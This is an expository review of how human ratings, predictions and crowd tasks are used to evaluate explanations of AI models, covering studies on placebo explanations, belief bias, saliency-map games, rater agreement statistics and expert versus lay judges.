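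Baer and colleagues also calculated the correlations between ratings and accuracy within each group. These were .28 to .43 with fully correct explanations and mostly near zero in the other groups, which suggests that people's sense of understanding predicts their accuracy only when the explanations are correct. That would be a problem, since researchers collect ratings partly to find out whether explanations are good.

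The two lowest groups are weak evidence for this conclusion, though. If everyone guessed on 20 items, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about .11, and the observed values were only .131 and .125. People within these groups therefore hardly differed in understanding, so there was little for their ratings to correlate with. The 85% group is more informative because some members predicted well, yet most of the correlations were close to zero. But with about 50 people per group, each correlation is uncertain by nearly .3 in either direction.

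Ratings look more reliable in the group averages than in the individual correlations. More people claimed to understand when the explanations were fully correct, so a researcher who used these claims to choose between the 100% and the 55% explanations would have chosen correctly. However, these participants had received feedback on 20 predictions, which gave them some chance to notice that the highlighted region was not helping. Workers who see an explanation once and rate it get no such feedback, and would probably find it harder to tell a shifted heat map from a correct one.

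Prediction accuracy was also an imperfect measure of understanding. Of the 23 people who predicted well from fully correct explanations, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some may have learned to use the heat map without understanding the AI's rule, and others may have had trouble putting an abstract shape into words.

The experiment has other limits. It used no real model or explanation method, and real methods can go wrong in ways other than highlighting a region slightly to one side. Every group received explanations, so we can't tell whether a 55% correct heat map is worse than none. The simulated AI also classified every curve correctly, so an explanation that was true of the AI was also right about the task. By contrast, an accurate heat map of a wolf classifier that relies on snow would highlight the snow.

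### Three saliency methods judged in three ways

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) used a real image classifier to compare ratings, predictions and mathematical scores for the same methods. They recruited graduates in information or communication technology, about half of whom had no experience with saliency maps, and analysed data from 166 of them. Each participant saw maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation.

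In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three images from one class with their saliency maps. They estimated what percentage of that class the classifier got right, then predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly. At the end they filled in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and answered questions about trust in the maps and in the classifier.

The ratings did not differ clearly between methods. Average satisfaction was 3.98 out of 5 for Grad-CAM, 3.91 for Guided Backpropagation and 3.87 for LIME, and the trust ratings were just as close. Given the size of the study, satisfaction with either of the other methods is unlikely to differ from satisfaction with Grad-CAM by much more than a third of a point.

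Participants predicted somewhat better with Grad-CAM. Their estimates of the classifier's accuracy were off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. They misjudged 37% of the individual images with Grad-CAM, 39% with Guided Backpropagation and 40% with LIME, but only the difference from LIME was significant. None of the methods helped very much, since someone guessing would misjudge 50% of the images.

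Yet another method, Guided Backpropagation, came first on four of the seven mathematical metrics, including two of the three meant to measure faithfulness. These scores are doubtful evidence in its favour, because its maps change little when researchers randomise the network's weights. The metrics were also inconsistently related to people's predictions. For example, participants estimated accuracy better when Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation maps were more concentrated on the object, but also when Grad-CAM or LIME maps were less stable under small changes to the image. These comparisons cover only 12 classes, so they may partly reflect which classes happened to be easy to judge.

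Grad-CAM's small advantage may come from how its maps were displayed. Kares and colleagues laid its colours over a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph behind LIME's maps was faint and Guided Backpropagation's maps had none, although all groups also saw the original image directly above the map. The methods tied in satisfaction, but each person saw only one of them. In an earlier study that Kares and colleagues cite, participants who ranked methods side by side preferred Grad-CAM to LIME. A forced choice might therefore have favoured Grad-CAM, which helped slightly more, though people would not necessarily have chosen it for that reason.

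### Explanations with nothing in them

Giving people placebo explanations, which contain no real information, is a more direct way to test what ratings respond to. The idea goes back to an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes how a researcher asked people who were about to use a library copying machine to let someone else go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when the reason was being in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

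Eiband and colleagues tried the same thing with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in information technology, split into three groups of ten, used it to plan meals. The first group saw no explanations. The second read placebo explanations, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third read that the algorithm used these details to calculate calorie needs and nutritional values.

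In each of the two groups that received explanations, eight of the ten people agreed that the explanations' scope and content were just right. Six people who received real explanations strongly agreed that these had made the algorithm more understandable, compared with two in the placebo group. Each group had ten people, and the researchers didn't test the differences for significance, so the study only suggests an effect.

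The experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* was larger and included a test. Shymanski and colleagues recruited 189 participants on Prolific to choose the best age for hypothetical people to claim their US Social Security pension. An online calculator supplied the right answers. During ten practice problems, one group received explanations of the rules behind the answers, one received placebo explanations with no new information, and one received only the answers. All three groups then attempted ten more problems without help.

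People who had read the real explanations made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group, and earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than both the placebo group and the group that received no explanations. The placebo group did no better than the group without explanations. Yet participants rated the real and placebo explanations as equally satisfying, even though they gave their ratings after a test that showed them how far off each answer was.

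This is strong evidence against using satisfaction to measure what people have learned, but weaker evidence about faithfulness. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, for a calculator with known rules, so participants didn't have to judge whether an explanation was true of an opaque model. Some participants may also have meant only that they were satisfied with the practice session.

Tests of performance need placebo controls too. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 Mechanical Turk workers to use explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices to choose the more accurate one. Workers whose explanations were random numbers presented as feature importance chose correctly 54.8% of the time, compared with 61.6% for workers who saw SHAP explanations. Workers who saw the weights of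 two kinds of simple linear model scored 50.9% and 54.2%, no better than the placebo group.

On one of the two versions of the data, workers given random explanations as a placebo chose correctly 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that workers ignored the explanations and picked the model with the smaller error on the example shown, which was the right choice in six out of ten cases. Without the placebo group, 60% would have looked like a modest benefit. SHAP reached 69.5% on the same data, about nine points above the placebo.

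### Trust, form and length

Trust in a system can diverge from ratings of its explanations. The students who saw LIME's explanations of the husky classifier trusted it less because the explanations were informative. In the nutrition experiment, placebo and real explanations produced similar levels of trust and had similar effects on what people chose. Nobody in the group without explanations took the app's recommended salad, but four out of ten did in each of the other groups.

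In other studies, explanations did not always raise trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether Eurovision songs had won or lost, and showed some of them an AI's predictions with "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but unfaithful. Fewer of these users followed the AI than users who got no explanation. A review that Kares and colleagues cite found that explanations raised trust in only about half of the studies that compared them with no explanations or random ones.

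The form of an explanation also affects how much people like it. In the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), which had a modest sample, people were more satisfied with interactive explanations and thought them more detailed, although interaction sometimes made the task more tiring to follow. *Features of Explainability* (2022) compared causal explanations, counterfactual explanations (which describe what would have changed the output) and plain descriptions. People found counterfactual explanations slightly more satisfying than descriptions, and causal explanations the least satisfying.

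To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to vary an explanation's wording, length or confidence while keeping its content fixed. The placebo experiments instead remove the content and keep a well-formed sentence containing "because". They show that such a sentence can be enough for a good rating, but they can't show how much its length or confident tone contributes.

### Explanations that match what people already believe

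People tend to accept an argument more readily if they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. For example, if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. People reject this argument more often than the same argument about cats, although both are valid.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, studied how this tendency affects comparisons of explanation methods. They used language models that answer a question by selecting words from a passage. A good model usually gave sensible answers. They trained a bad one to find the question's last word in the passage and give it as the answer. Mechanical Turk workers had to predict each model's answer, with or without highlights on the ten words that an explanation method scored as most important.

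Without highlights, workers predicted the bad model's answer only 16% of the time and gave the true answer 48% of the time, even though they saw the model's answer after every question. They apparently kept expecting the model to answer as a person would.

The ranking of the two explanation methods depended on the model. For the good model, workers correctly predicted 84% of answers with integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one) and 79% with plain gradients. For the bad model, the figures were 58% and 69%. A researcher who tested only the good model, as most do, would have recommended integrated gradients, which did worse when the model behaved strangely.

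The same thing happened when workers used explanations to choose the better of two models. Both methods worked well when one model was good and the other was bad. When the second model was mediocre, workers chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients. In about half of their comments on integrated gradients in this comparison, workers complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. González and colleagues note that integrated gradients may still have been more faithful. If so, the workers were blaming the explanations for the models' own reliance on irrelevant words.

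Belief bias can distort prediction tests as well as ratings, because people can predict a model that mostly agrees with them without learning anything from the explanation. Hase and Bansal guarded against this by making the network wrong on half the inputs, and Baer and colleagues by using curves that nobody had any beliefs about.

Researchers disagree about whether to show explanations during the test. Hase and Bansal left them out because an explanation might give away the answer. González and colleagues included them, arguing that without them the task becomes so hard that people fall back on their beliefs. Both objections seem right. Highlighting the answer makes the test easier to pass without understanding, but a test that nobody can pass can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

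In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) studied how convincing people find explanations of wrong answers. They ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, mostly on recognizing bird species, which few workers would know much about. They compared Grad-CAM with three models that have built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to parts of training images. In one task, workers saw the explanation for a prediction, but not the predicted label, and judged whether the prediction was correct.

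| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions that workers believed | Wrong predictions that workers believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

On average, workers found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They may be right, but the experiment had no group without explanations, and workers may simply have assumed that a classifier is usually right. The difference between the figures for correct and wrong predictions is more informative, because a general tendency to believe the classifier would raise both. Explanations from BagNet and ProtoPNet helped workers somewhat to tell correct predictions from wrong ones, while those from Grad-CAM and ProtoTree barely helped.

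An explanation of a wrong prediction can still be faithful. It may accurately show which part of the bird caused the model's error, and that part may look like good evidence to someone who doesn't know birds. The result is therefore about whether people can use explanations to catch errors, and a faithful explanation could fail this test.

In a second task, workers saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the one they thought was correct. They could not accept all four, so a general tendency to agree could affect the results less. With Grad-CAM explanations for bird images, workers chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was correct, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

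Workers rated their own understanding of the method three times on a five-point scale. The average was 3.7 after the instructions and 3.8 after the task, then fell to 3.5 after they saw their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better. Still, workers wanted a model without explanations to be 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it over one with explanations. They evidently valued explanations, even though they often could not use them to spot mistakes.

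### A guessing game as ground truth

In *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021) adapted the online game Peek-a-boom to create a crowd test that would depend less on taste. In the original game, one player reveals parts of a picture and the other guesses what it shows. In their version, the saliency map determines which parts are revealed. The worker first sees the 5% of pixels with the highest scores, and more appear after each wrong answer or "I don't know". The sooner workers recognise the object, the better the method's score.

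The score is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of the image revealed. If rᵢ is the share revealed at step i and aᵢ the proportion of workers who answer correctly at that point, then

score = Σᵢ ½ · (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) · (aᵢ + aᵢ₋₁)

About 3,200 workers played the game with photographs of food and animals. Grad-CAM scored highest on both, at 0.639 for food and 0.752 for animals. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.469 and 0.696, and two other gradient methods scored between 0.396 and 0.608. Revealing pixels at random scored 0.334 and 0.354.

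Asking workers to guess the object in a photograph is more objective than asking which map they like, because each guess is right or wrong. But the workers neither see nor predict the classifier's output, so a program that found the object and ignored the classifier would probably do very well.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may recognise an aeroplane by the sky around it. An accurate saliency map would then reveal the sky first and get a low score.

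Grad-CAM also has an advantage that has little to do with the model. It highlights connected patches, while the other methods scatter their highest scores across separate pixels. Lu and colleagues think this is probably why Grad-CAM did best. A patch of fur is easier to recognise than the same number of pixels spread over the whole picture, so random pixels are a weak control. Comparing Grad-CAM with randomly placed patches of the same size would have shown how much of its lead came from highlighting connected patches.

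The researchers then treated the crowd results as ground truth and used them to rank four automatic tests of saliency maps. The test that best matched the crowd results keeps only the highest-scoring pixels and checks whether the classifier still recognises the image. This is not very surprising, since the test is almost the same as the crowd's task, with the classifier in place of a person. The test that matched least well removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how quickly the classifier fails. On the food photographs, removing the pixels that Grad-CAM scored highest reduced the classifier's performance less than removing pixels at random.

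One of these tests must be misleading about Grad-CAM, but the comparison cannot show which. Lu and colleagues suggest that removing scattered pixels confuses the classifier in the same way as adding noise, so the damage need not mean the pixels were important. This is a fair objection, but assuming from the start that the crowd result is correct means counting every disagreement against the automatic test, even when the test is right and the classifier and the workers rely on different things. The ranking is also coarse, because each correlation compares the order of only four methods and the random baseline.

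More workers would not solve this problem. Grad-CAM still ranked first when the researchers used, on average, fewer than one worker per image and method, so the crowd result was already stable. A follow-up, *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024), recruited 800 workers to evaluate seven methods on text and found notable differences from the results on images. Researchers could make the game a test of the model by counting a guess as correct when it matches the classifier's answer and including many images that the classifier gets wrong.

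## Agreement between raters, and between experts and lay people

Workers may disagree so much that their ratings are mostly noise, or they may agree on something false. Reliability is how consistently different raters give the same answer about the same item, and validity is whether their answers measure what the researcher wants to know. Two bathroom scales that both read three kilos too heavy are reliable, but neither gives a valid weight. A researcher can calculate reliability from the ratings alone, but to check whether ratings are a valid measure of faithfulness, the researcher also needs another way to find out which explanations are faithful.

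### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters label the same 100 explanations "good" or "bad". Both say "good" for 82 of them and "bad" for 2. For 8 explanations only the first rater says "good", and for another 8 only the second does. They agree on 84, so their raw agreement is .84.

This sounds impressive, but each rater says "good" 90% of the time. Two people who did that at random, without reading anything, would agree on "good" in .9 × .9 = .81 of cases and on "bad" in .1 × .1 = .01, which makes .82 by luck alone. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It divides the raters' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

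κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (.84 − .82) / (1 − .82) = .11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the two raters had both said "good" for 42 explanations and "bad" for 42, with the same 16 disagreements, raw agreement would still be .84, but chance agreement would fall to .50 and kappa would rise to .68. So a low kappa doesn't always mean the raters were careless. When nearly all the explanations in a study are good, raters have few chances to show they can recognise a bad one.

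Cohen's kappa compares two raters who both label every item, and in its basic form it treats every disagreement as equally serious. Crowd studies often have more than two raters, each of whom may see only some of the items, and many use five-point scales. Krippendorff's alpha (α) handles all of this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. With squared differences on a five-point scale, ratings of 4 and 5 for the same explanation add 1 to the disagreement, while ratings of 1 and 5 add 16. For the 100 "good" or "bad" labels above, alpha is .12, almost the same as kappa.

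Low agreement between individuals need not ruin a study, because researchers usually average several ratings. If r is the reliability of a single rater, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

If the correlation between two raters is r = .4, the average of three raters has a reliability of .67, and the average of ten has .87. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ between workers, so if every worker is biased toward well-formed sentences, the average keeps that bias in full.

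Raters who share a background can also make the same errors. Peters and Carman reviewed over 200 user studies in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* and found that most sampled only Western populations but drew conclusions about people in general. Psychologists have found that many people in Western, individualist countries explain things differently from many people elsewhere. High agreement among Western raters may therefore partly reflect a shared idea of what a good explanation sounds like.

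### Who marks the words, and what they were told

When researchers score explanation methods by their overlap with words that crowdworkers marked, they treat those marks as the right answers. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much the marks depend on who makes them and how the task is worded. Published datasets often omit these details. Among the seven datasets in ERASER, a widely used benchmark of this kind, Chiang and Lee found three with information about the workers but no detailed instructions, and four with instructions but little about the workers.

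Mechanical Turk workers saw 100 sentences from film reviews and 100 commonsense questions, each with its correct label or answer, and marked the words that supported it. Three workers marked each text, for $0.08 apiece.

Mechanical Turk lets researchers select workers by approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. On the commonsense questions, Chiang and Lee found that about 17% of submissions from workers with rates above 80% had no words marked, although they had told workers that they would reject blank submissions. For workers with rates above 95%, the figure was about 1.7%. Even in this group, some workers marked only the first word, missed obviously important words or seemed to mark words at random. Some workers with the platform's "Master" qualification also did consistently poor work. Chiang and Lee eventually ran a trial task and picked reliable workers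 by hand.

They then gave these workers seven instructions. Four were vague and asked for "words" or "parts" that "support" the label or are "critical" for predicting it. Another was concrete and told workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of the label. The last two repeated one of the vague instructions and added sample answers with either a few key words or longer phrases marked.

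The precise instruction produced the highest agreement on film reviews. Under the other instructions kappa was much lower, and sample answers did not raise it. Chiang and Lee plot the average kappas on a scale that ends at .5, which suggests agreement was moderate at best. Agreement on the commonsense questions was higher, perhaps because the texts were shorter and people disagree less about common sense than about what makes a film good.

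The researchers also compared the workers' marks with five explanation methods applied to one sentiment classifier. For each sentence they took the method's highest-scoring words, about as many as the workers had marked, and calculated kappa with whichever of the three workers matched best. These are the results for the three highest-scoring methods on film reviews. (Smooth gradient averages the gradient over several slightly noisy copies of the input.)

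| Instruction to workers | Share of words marked | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Smooth gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words whose removal would lower your confidence | 21% | .42 | .47 | .42 |
| Words critical for predicting the sentiment | 29% | .42 | .40 | .43 |
| Parts that support the sentiment | 32% | .39 | .42 | .40 |
| Words that support the sentiment | 36% | .42 | .39 | .41 |
| Parts that support it, with short sample answers | 36% | .42 | .37 | .40 |
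| Parts critical for predicting it | 38% | .42 | .35 | .42 |
| Parts that support it, with long sample answers | 45% | .41 | .34 | .41 |

Integrated gradients ranks first under two of the instructions and third under the other five. Its score tends to fall as workers mark more words, while the scores of the other two methods hardly change. Its top few words may match the ones people choose, with less agreement further down the list. The classifier, sentences and explanations were identical in every row. Only the instructions to the workers changed, so the change in ranking can't reflect a change in faithfulness.

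The differences are fairly small, and some may be noise, since there were only 100 sentences and no significance tests. Changing the dataset had a larger effect. On the commonsense questions, integrated gradients scored .29 to .36 under every instruction, while the two other gradient methods scored .55 to .61. The model answered only 48.5% of these questions correctly, and Chiang and Lee suspect that this made it harder to explain.

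Occlusion removes one word at a time and measures how much the model's output changes. The precise instruction asked workers to imagine almost the same thing, and on film reviews occlusion matched their marks slightly better under that instruction than under most others. But its kappa was still only .34, lower than that of any gradient method. Evidently, removing a word affected the model's confidence rather differently from how workers imagined it would affect their own.

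### Raters who agree and are wrong

To test whether agreement implies correctness, researchers need questions about a model that they already know the answers to. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, created 50 such questions using DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. Both are reasoning models, which are language models that write out their steps before answering. People often read this text as an account of how the model reached its answer. Levy and colleagues asked whether readers can tell which earlier sentences affect what the model writes later.

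The models solved 15 school maths problems, all of them correctly. The researchers split each reasoning text into sentences, chose one as the target, deleted a single earlier sentence and had the model write the target again. They turned off the randomness in the model's output, so any change had to come from the deletion. If M is the model, q the problem and s₁, s₂, … the sentences, then sentence c influences target t when

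M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) differs in meaning from M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

Another language model scored how similar the old and new sentences were, out of 10. The researchers counted scores of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the rest. They checked 200 of these judgments by hand and agreed with all of them.

Levy and colleagues recruited 80 native English speakers with university degrees on Prolific and promised bonuses to the best performers. Each question showed the problem, the reasoning up to the target sentence, and four marked sentences, only one of which changed the target when deleted. As a hint, participants saw how the changed target sentence began.

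On average, participants got 29% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. The best score was 48% and the worst 12%. People with a STEM background did no better than others (28% and 30%), and neither education nor experience with AI made a significant difference. Neither participants' confidence beforehand nor the time they spent on a question predicted whether they would do well. However, scores varied only a little more than they would have by chance, so there was little skill for these factors to predict, and a small advantage for some group could have gone unnoticed.

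On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer out of four, far more often than chance would produce. The majority was right on 10 of these 25 questions, or 40%. (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) This is better than the average individual, but random guessing would get 10 or more right about 7% of the time. A researcher who had no answer key and relied on the majority would have been wrong on most of these questions.

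The overall average hides a large difference between the models. Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's texts but only 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. To do worse than guessing, people must share an idea of which sentences matter that leads them away from the right answer. Levy and colleagues found the difference between models highly significant, but their test accounted only for variation between participants, not between questions. With only about 25 questions per model, a few unusual questions could explain much of the difference.

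Some of the questions are odd. In the paper's illustration, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though the obvious choice is the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model starts to write that it should first find something. Deleting the sentence that gives the length makes no difference, presumably because the length is also in the problem.

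This raises the objection that deletion picks out filler, which affects the order or tone of the text but has nothing to do with the reasoning. The paper's appendix shows in full eight of the questions on which participants largely agreed, and these partly support the objection. In two of them the right answer is filler, and the majority was wrong on both. In one, the model works out the price of 16 glasses and then writes "Wait, is that right?" It skips this check if the researchers delete its opening words, "Okay, let's see." The opening influences the model, perhaps by setting a hesitant tone, but few readers would call it a step in the reasoning.

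The right answer has real content in the other six questions, and the majority chose it in four. So filler isn't the whole explanation, although eight examples are too few to show how common filler is among all 50 questions.

One of the remaining mistakes has a different cause. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most participants chose the sentence that first gives this ratio. The calculation needs the ratio, but the model had repeated it just before the target sentence, so deleting the first mention changed nothing. The right answer was the sentence that gives Seattle's number of sheep.

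Participants seem to have looked for the sentence that logically supports the target, while the experiment measured which deletion would change the model's next sentence. The instructions did ask about deletion, so the scoring was fair, but Levy and colleagues overstate the result a little when they call it "a fundamental limitation" of human readers. They tested only influence on the next sentence, not on the final answer. The study does show that a clear majority of raters can agree on a reading of the text that is wrong about the model, and that the ratings alone would not reveal the mistake.

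### Professional translators and crowdworkers

If lay people are unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask experts. Machine translation is a good test of how much this helps, because a professional translator can check a translation against the original.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compares crowd ratings of Chinese–English and English–German translations with errors marked by professional translators. The two sets of judgments correlated poorly and ranked the translation systems quite differently. Many automatic metrics matched the professionals better than the crowd did. The paper therefore questions earlier conclusions that relied on crowd ratings, especially about high-quality systems.

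Expertise was only part of the difference, because the rating task also mattered. When professionals marked errors, their marks showed that human translations were much better than machine ones, but this large gap did not appear when professionals used simpler rating methods. The task also mattered when Chiang and Lee gave workers a more precise instruction.

Professionals don't agree completely even when they follow a detailed procedure. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports their pairwise agreement as .584 for English–German and .412 for Chinese–English, which is still higher than with the simpler methods.

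The translators' great advantage was that they could read the original text. To have the same advantage when judging an explanation, a rater would need to see the model's computation, which experts usually can't see any more than crowdworkers can. The translation result therefore doesn't establish that interpretability researchers should also replace crowdworkers with experts.

### Experts on the subject

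Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how far knowledge of a subject protects people from bad explanations. They gave 136 people a bird identification test and used the scores to divide them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Each participant then named the species in 12 photographs, saw an AI's answer with an explanation, and could change their own answer. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on half of them and gave an incorrect explanation for half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones.

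Some participants read an explanation, for example that the bird has a yellow belly and a grey head. Others saw the three training images most similar to the photograph, according to features extracted by a neural network.

Without the AI, non-experts named only 6% to 8% of the species correctly, so they depended almost entirely on it. With its help, those who read explanations in words got 49% right when the explanations were correct and 43% when they were incorrect. Those who saw similar images got 49% and 37% right. Experts named 46% to 48% of the species correctly on their own and 55% to 57% with the AI. Even when the explanations were incorrect, experts with the AI did better than the AI alone. Incorrect explanations also made non-experts less willing to accept correct answers, and this effect was significantly weaker among experts.

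Baer and colleagues mention a later experiment on architectural styles in which incorrect explanations made people worse at the task, both while they had the explanations and afterwards, when they had to do it alone.

However, an explanation in the bird study could be incorrect and still faithful to the network. Morrison and colleagues called an explanation in words incorrect if it contradicted a field guide's description of the species the AI had named, and a set of three images incorrect if at least two showed other species. For example, when the AI correctly identified a Nashville warbler, the three most similar images showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart. That set counts as incorrect, yet it may show quite accurately which birds the network treats as similar. The experiment measured whether people can cope with explanations that don't fit the answer,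 and knowledge of birds clearly helps with that.

Knowledge of birds could also mislead experts. When they were right at first and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer only 29% of the time if all three images showed the species the AI had named, compared with 57% if at least two did not. Three matching images look like good evidence for the AI's answer, even when it is wrong. Part of the difference may arise because some of the other sets showed the true species, which supported the expert's own answer. This comparison is of little use for judging non-experts, who had almost no correct first answers to give up.

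The study also varied the tone of the explanations while keeping their content the same, which the placebo experiments did not do. Some explanations said that the bird "definitely" or "clearly" had certain features, others said that it "might" have them, and others did neither. Tone had no significant effect on how people used the AI's advice. This is some evidence that confident wording does not easily persuade people, though it might still improve ratings. The researchers later asked when people would prefer each kind of wording, and 31 of the 136 mentioned matching it to the AI's confidence in its answer.

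Knowledge of the subject also affects how people judge explanations. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 people similar examples as explanations of how a network had read handwritten digits. The digits were either the familiar kind or from Kannada, a script used in southern India. The script greatly affected how correct and helpful people found the explanations.

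### People who know about AI

The experts in these experiments knew about birds or digits. People who study AI have a different kind of knowledge, so they might judge explanations by different standards.

Experts and lay people want much the same things from explanations. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 crowdworkers with investing experience to rate the importance of 12 criteria for explanations from 1 to 5. Each specialist considered one of five applications, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, while the crowdworkers all considered an AI that gives investment advice. The crowdworkers first had to pass a training task on what the criteria meant.

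| Criterion | Specialists | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.30 | 4.38 |
| Openness about the explanation's limits | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| Interactivity | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| Consistency with what the user already knows | 3.23 | 3.71 |
| Fit with the user's needs and preferences | 3.14 | 3.88 |

Both groups ranked faithfulness first of the 12 criteria, and ranked consistency with what the user already knows, which is close to plausibility, tenth. So when researchers rank methods by what crowdworkers find convincing, they use a standard that crowdworkers consider less important than faithfulness.

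Priorities also depended on what the explanation was for. For auditing a model, both groups rated faithfulness clearly highest (4.54 from specialists and 4.78 from crowdworkers). For finding out what a system can do, both ranked ease of understanding above faithfulness. Liao and colleagues conclude that people will accept some loss of faithfulness for that use in return for an explanation they can grasp quickly. The groups differed most on personalisation, which crowdworkers valued considerably more. Specialists also gave interactivity one of their highest ratings for decision support, but crowdworkers did not.

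These are opinions about imagined situations from fairly small samples. They show that lay people and specialists care about faithfulness, but not that either group can recognise it.

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed explanations to 96 students on a university AI course and 83 Mechanical Turk workers with no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. All three robots took the same actions because the same program controlled them. For each possible action, the program had learned an estimate of future reward, called a Q-value, and it always chose the action with the highest Q-value.

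The robots differed only in how they explained their actions. One gave reasons in ordinary language, which a separate language system generated to sound like a person thinking aloud. Another only announced each action, such as "I will move right". The third displayed the Q-values without explaining what they were or which action each belonged to. Participants ranked the robots on confidence, intelligence, friendliness, understandability and willingness to give them a second chance.

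Overall, the robot that gave reasons ranked highest, and AI students and crowdworkers did not differ significantly in how they ranked it. The students preferred it on all five questions, while the crowdworkers clearly preferred it only on friendliness and otherwise rated it about the same as the robot that announced its actions.

The AI students ranked the robot with the numbers higher than the crowdworkers did. They also judged it more intelligent than the robot that announced its actions, even though they found it harder to understand. A few guessed roughly what the numbers were, and many who did not still assumed they could use them to find faults in the robot. Some crowdworkers were instead impressed because they could not understand the robot. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

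Ehsan and colleagues call this "unwarranted faith in numbers". That is reasonable, because nobody could learn from unlabeled numbers why the robot moved. But of the three explanations, only the numbers came directly from the way the program chose an action. The robot that gave reasons produced sentences that were designed to be plausible and played no part in its choices. Most of the AI students had recently studied this kind of program, yet they too preferred the plausible reasons. When they gave the numbers credit, it was mostly because numbers looked like the output of an algorithm. Random digits would have looked the same, so a version of the experiment with random digits would have been a useful control.

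### Knowing the model itself

Neither kind of expertise gives a rater access to the model. One of the incorrect explanations in the bird study attributed a black wing to the yellow-billed cuckoo, which is brown with a white belly. An ornithologist would spot the error at once, but couldn't tell from knowledge of cuckoos whether the classifier had responded to something black in the photograph, in which case the explanation is faithful, or the explanation system had added the black wing with no basis in the classifier's behavior.

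Experts on the subject therefore give a better-informed judgment of plausibility, and some researchers define the term that way. In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) call an explanation plausible if it is consistent with the judgment of domain experts. They used GPT-4 as their expert, after checking that it ranked words in much the same order as a human researcher. Given only the text and its label, GPT-4 picked words that in most tests affected the classifiers' outputs more than the words chosen by gradient and attention methods. It did worse than Shapley values, which the researchers calculated by querying the classifiers. One would expect this result if the classifiers mostly relied on the words that a sensible reader would choose.

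For some questions, subject experts are the right people to ask. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) had people with expertise in ornithology and birding rank explanations by how useful they were for distinguishing two species. If an explanation is meant to teach people to recognise birds, ornithologists are much better judges than crowdworkers, and it may not matter how the classifier reached its answer. If the explanation is faithful, subject experts can also recognise that a classifier relies on bad evidence, as the students did with the snow behind the wolves.

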